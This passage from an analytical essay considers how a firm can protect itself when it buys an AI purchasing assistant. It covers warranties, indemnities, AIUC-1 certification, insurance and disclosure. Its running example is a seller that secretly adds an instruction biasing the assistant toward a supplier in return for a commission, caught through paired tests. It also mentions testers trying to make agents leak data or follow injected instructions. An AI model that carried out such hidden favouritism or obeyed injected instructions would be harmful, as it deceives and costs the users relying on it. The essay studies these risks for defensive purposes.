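where each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded. With invented but plausible chances of 30%, 50% and 60%, the product is 9%, and the expected compensation is $3,600 before legal fees. The firm still bears most of the loss. The seller also comes out ahead, since $3,600 is much less than $12,800. Cheating stops paying only when the combined probability passes 32%.

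Discovery is the weakest step. A firm that ran a paired test before every large purchase might raise the chance of discovery to 90%. If a deposited copy of the text also raised the chance of proof to 80%, expected compensation would be about $17,300, and a seller who cared only about money would have reason to stay honest. Without the testing and the deposit, the warranty does little to deter a dishonest seller.

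The firm may be unable to collect compensation because the seller is one person in another country, known only by a user name, or a company with no assets. Even a seller with money may have a contract that limits its liability to a year's fees. On a $1,000 subscription, that limit would reduce the expected compensation at 9% to $90. Many courts won't let a seller use such a limit to escape liability for its own fraud, but the firm would then have to prove that the bias was deliberate, which is harder than proving that it existed.

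A lawsuit over $40,000 can easily cost more than $40,000. The parties could use a cheap form of arbitration and agree in advance on a fixed payment for each proven breach, so that nobody has to calculate the loss. Courts in some legal systems won't enforce a fixed sum that is far out of proportion to the buyer's interest.

### Notice of changes and indemnities

A private buyer can also copy parts of GSA's clause. Under that clause, a federal contractor replacing a model must first use reasonable efforts to give the agency overlapping access to the old and new models, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava recommends similar terms for private contracts and suggests using the overlap to run the same cases through both models. For the purchasing assistant, the firm should also ask for notice before changes to the instructions take effect.

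Sellers don't control every change. If OpenAI retires the model behind an assistant, the assistant's seller may learn of it only when other developers do. GSA requires the contractor to pass on such news within five business days, but the firm would still have to compare hashes to catch a change the seller doesn't disclose.

An indemnity is a promise to cover certain losses, most often from claims by outsiders. If the assistant leaked a supplier's confidential prices and the supplier sued the firm, the seller would pay. An indemnity suits leaks fairly well, because the injured supplier has a reason to find out and complain. A biased recommendation creates no such claim unless a losing supplier discovers it, and a standard indemnity wouldn't cover the firm's own overpayments, so the firm would have to ask for that coverage separately. Like a warranty, an indemnity is worth little if the seller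 is insolvent.

### AIUC-1 and insurance

Insurance can pay when a seller can't. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and linked insurance to it. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. To earn a certificate, a company must let an independent auditor examine its policies and controls and let testers try to make its agent leak data, follow injected instructions, give harmful or invented answers, or misuse its tools. Under AIUC's original terms, a certificate lasts a year and testing continues at least every quarter.

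This arrangement gives the insurer a reason to care whether the tests are good because, unlike a marketplace, it has to pay claims if it approves a bad agent. For leaks and invented answers, that is an improvement on a badge from the seller.

The incentive works only for losses that lead to claims. If nobody notices that the purchasing assistant favours a supplier, nobody files a claim, and the insurer loses nothing by leaving such bias out of its tests. AIUC-1's main categories don't fit a secret commission well, but the standard allows for risks that a customer defines, so a large buyer could ask for paired tests on suppliers' names.

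A more basic limit of insurance is that liability policies commonly exclude harm the insured company causes on purpose. The seller's insurer might pay if carelessness made the assistant biased, but could refuse if the seller wrote the forty-first line for a commission. A firm worried about deliberate bias would need its own policy against fraud by suppliers, and would still have to discover the fraud before making a claim.

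### How much the seller has to reveal

The seller has a legitimate interest in hiding the forty honest lines of the configuration, which a rival could copy, but not in hiding the existence of a commission. An honest seller loses nothing by declaring that it takes no commission, while a seller that does take one is hiding it mainly from the person it harms. The firm would learn most of what it needs to know about motive from a declaration of payments, without seeing any of the text.

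The firm also needs to know about conditions that change the assistant's behaviour. These are harder for the seller to disclose, because a legitimate rule about order size may be part of what makes the product good. The seller could describe such a rule in general terms, for example by stating that the assistant gives more weight to delivery records on orders above $50,000. That would tell buyers which orders to test, though rivals would also learn a little from it.

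If the buyer and seller can't agree on disclosure, their contract can leave the choice to the seller. If paired tests show that the assistant favors one supplier, the contract could presume that the seller has broken the warranty unless it lets a confidential expert read the instructions and inspect the accounts. An honest seller whose assistant had failed by chance, or because of the underlying model, could then clear its name without showing the text to a customer. A seller that preferred to keep the text from everyone could refuse the inspection and pay for the presumed breach.
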